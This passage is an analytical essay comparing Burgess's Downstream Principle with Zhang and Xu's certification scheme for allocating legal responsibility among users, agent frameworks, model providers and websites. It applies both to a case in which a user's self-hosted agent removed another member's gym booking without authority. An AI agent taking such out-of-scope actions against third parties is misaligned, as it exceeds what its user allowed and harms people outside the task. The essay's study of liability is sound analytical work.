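Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, starts from promise theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. Its basic rule is that no party can make a promise on behalf of another. Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this rule, which makes whoever receives an offer or an instruction responsible for deciding whether to accept it. Burgess looks first at the recipient, who could have refused, rather than at the supplier at the start of the chain, whom most people instinctively blame.

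The principle gives each link in an agent's chain its own responsibility. The model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt. The framework is responsible for acting on that response, even an inappropriate one, because it could have rejected the response. A tool or website is responsible for allowing the access that the framework requests. The user has "final responsibility" for choosing to use the whole chain, and accepting a product's terms makes her responsible for using it safely, apart from serious bugs. Burgess also assigns "ultimate responsibility" to the agent and its owner, including for cleaning up any mess involving third parties, but accepts that negligence can shift the blame.

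As part of their certification scheme, Zhang and Xu propose that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The company that provides the agent would be responsible for actions outside the user's authorisation, unsafe automation and missing logs. The site would be responsible for negligent security and for arbitrarily blocking certified agents, users for deliberate misuse and for knowingly overriding required warnings, and an independent certifier for grossly negligent reviews. Zhang and Xu offer this as a useful principle and do not derive it from their economic model.

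The proposals give different answers in the gym case.

| Party | Burgess | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Bird as user | Final responsibility for using the chain | Little, since he did not ask for the removal |
| Bird as owner and configurer | Ultimate responsibility for his agent | No separate entry |
| OpenClaw | Its framework carried out the model's request | Responsible for out-of-scope actions, if it counts as the provider |
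| Anthropic | Its model produced the request, but the framework could have refused it | No separate entry; could be part of the provider |
| Gym and its software maker | The site accepted the cancellation | Responsible for negligent security |

Burgess rightly recognises that each part of the system had a chance to refuse. This also explains why a vendor cannot simply blame the model, since ordinary software carries out every tool call. But Burgess too quickly infers responsibility for the result from the ability to refuse. Bird could have refused to use an agent at all, just as a passenger could refuse to board a plane, but that does little to help a court decide who should pay when something goes wrong. The claim that accepting the terms transfers responsibility is also weaker in law than in the theory, because consumer law overrides some terms and none of them bind people who never agreed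 to them.

The displaced member does not fit into Burgess's chain because the agent made her no offer and she had no chance to refuse anything. The booking site was the nearest party that could have refused on her behalf, but it accepted a cancellation from someone who had no right to make it. Under the Downstream Principle, the case for holding the site responsible is therefore at least as strong as the case for holding Bird responsible, even though Burgess gives the user final responsibility.

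Zhang and Xu's principle applies more directly to the site, because its operator could have prevented the removal with a single permission check. It also gives the parties with technical control a reason to invest in safety. A user who bears the loss from every failure can only stop using agents or watch them more closely, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that closer watching has limited effect.

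Zhang and Xu's allocation fits self-hosted agents poorly because it assumes that a company provides the agent and controls how it runs. Bird installed OpenClaw, connected a model and gave the agent his login, so he did much of what they expect of a provider. Yet they hold account holders responsible only for deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding warnings, which would excuse an owner who carelessly gave an agent unlimited access. Their own principle suggests that people who configure an agent should answer for the settings they chose and could reasonably have understood, while the framework's supplier should answer for the defaults.

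Several parties may also have had good opportunities to prevent the same harm, and working out who had the best one could cost far more than a gym class. Zhang and Xu suggest addressing this with insurance, compliance bonds and fast dispute resolution. The simplest solution for the displaced member would be for the gym to restore her place or refund her immediately, then recover the cost from its software supplier or from Bird. She would not need to find out whose agent removed her, which model it used or whether anyone had read the prompts.
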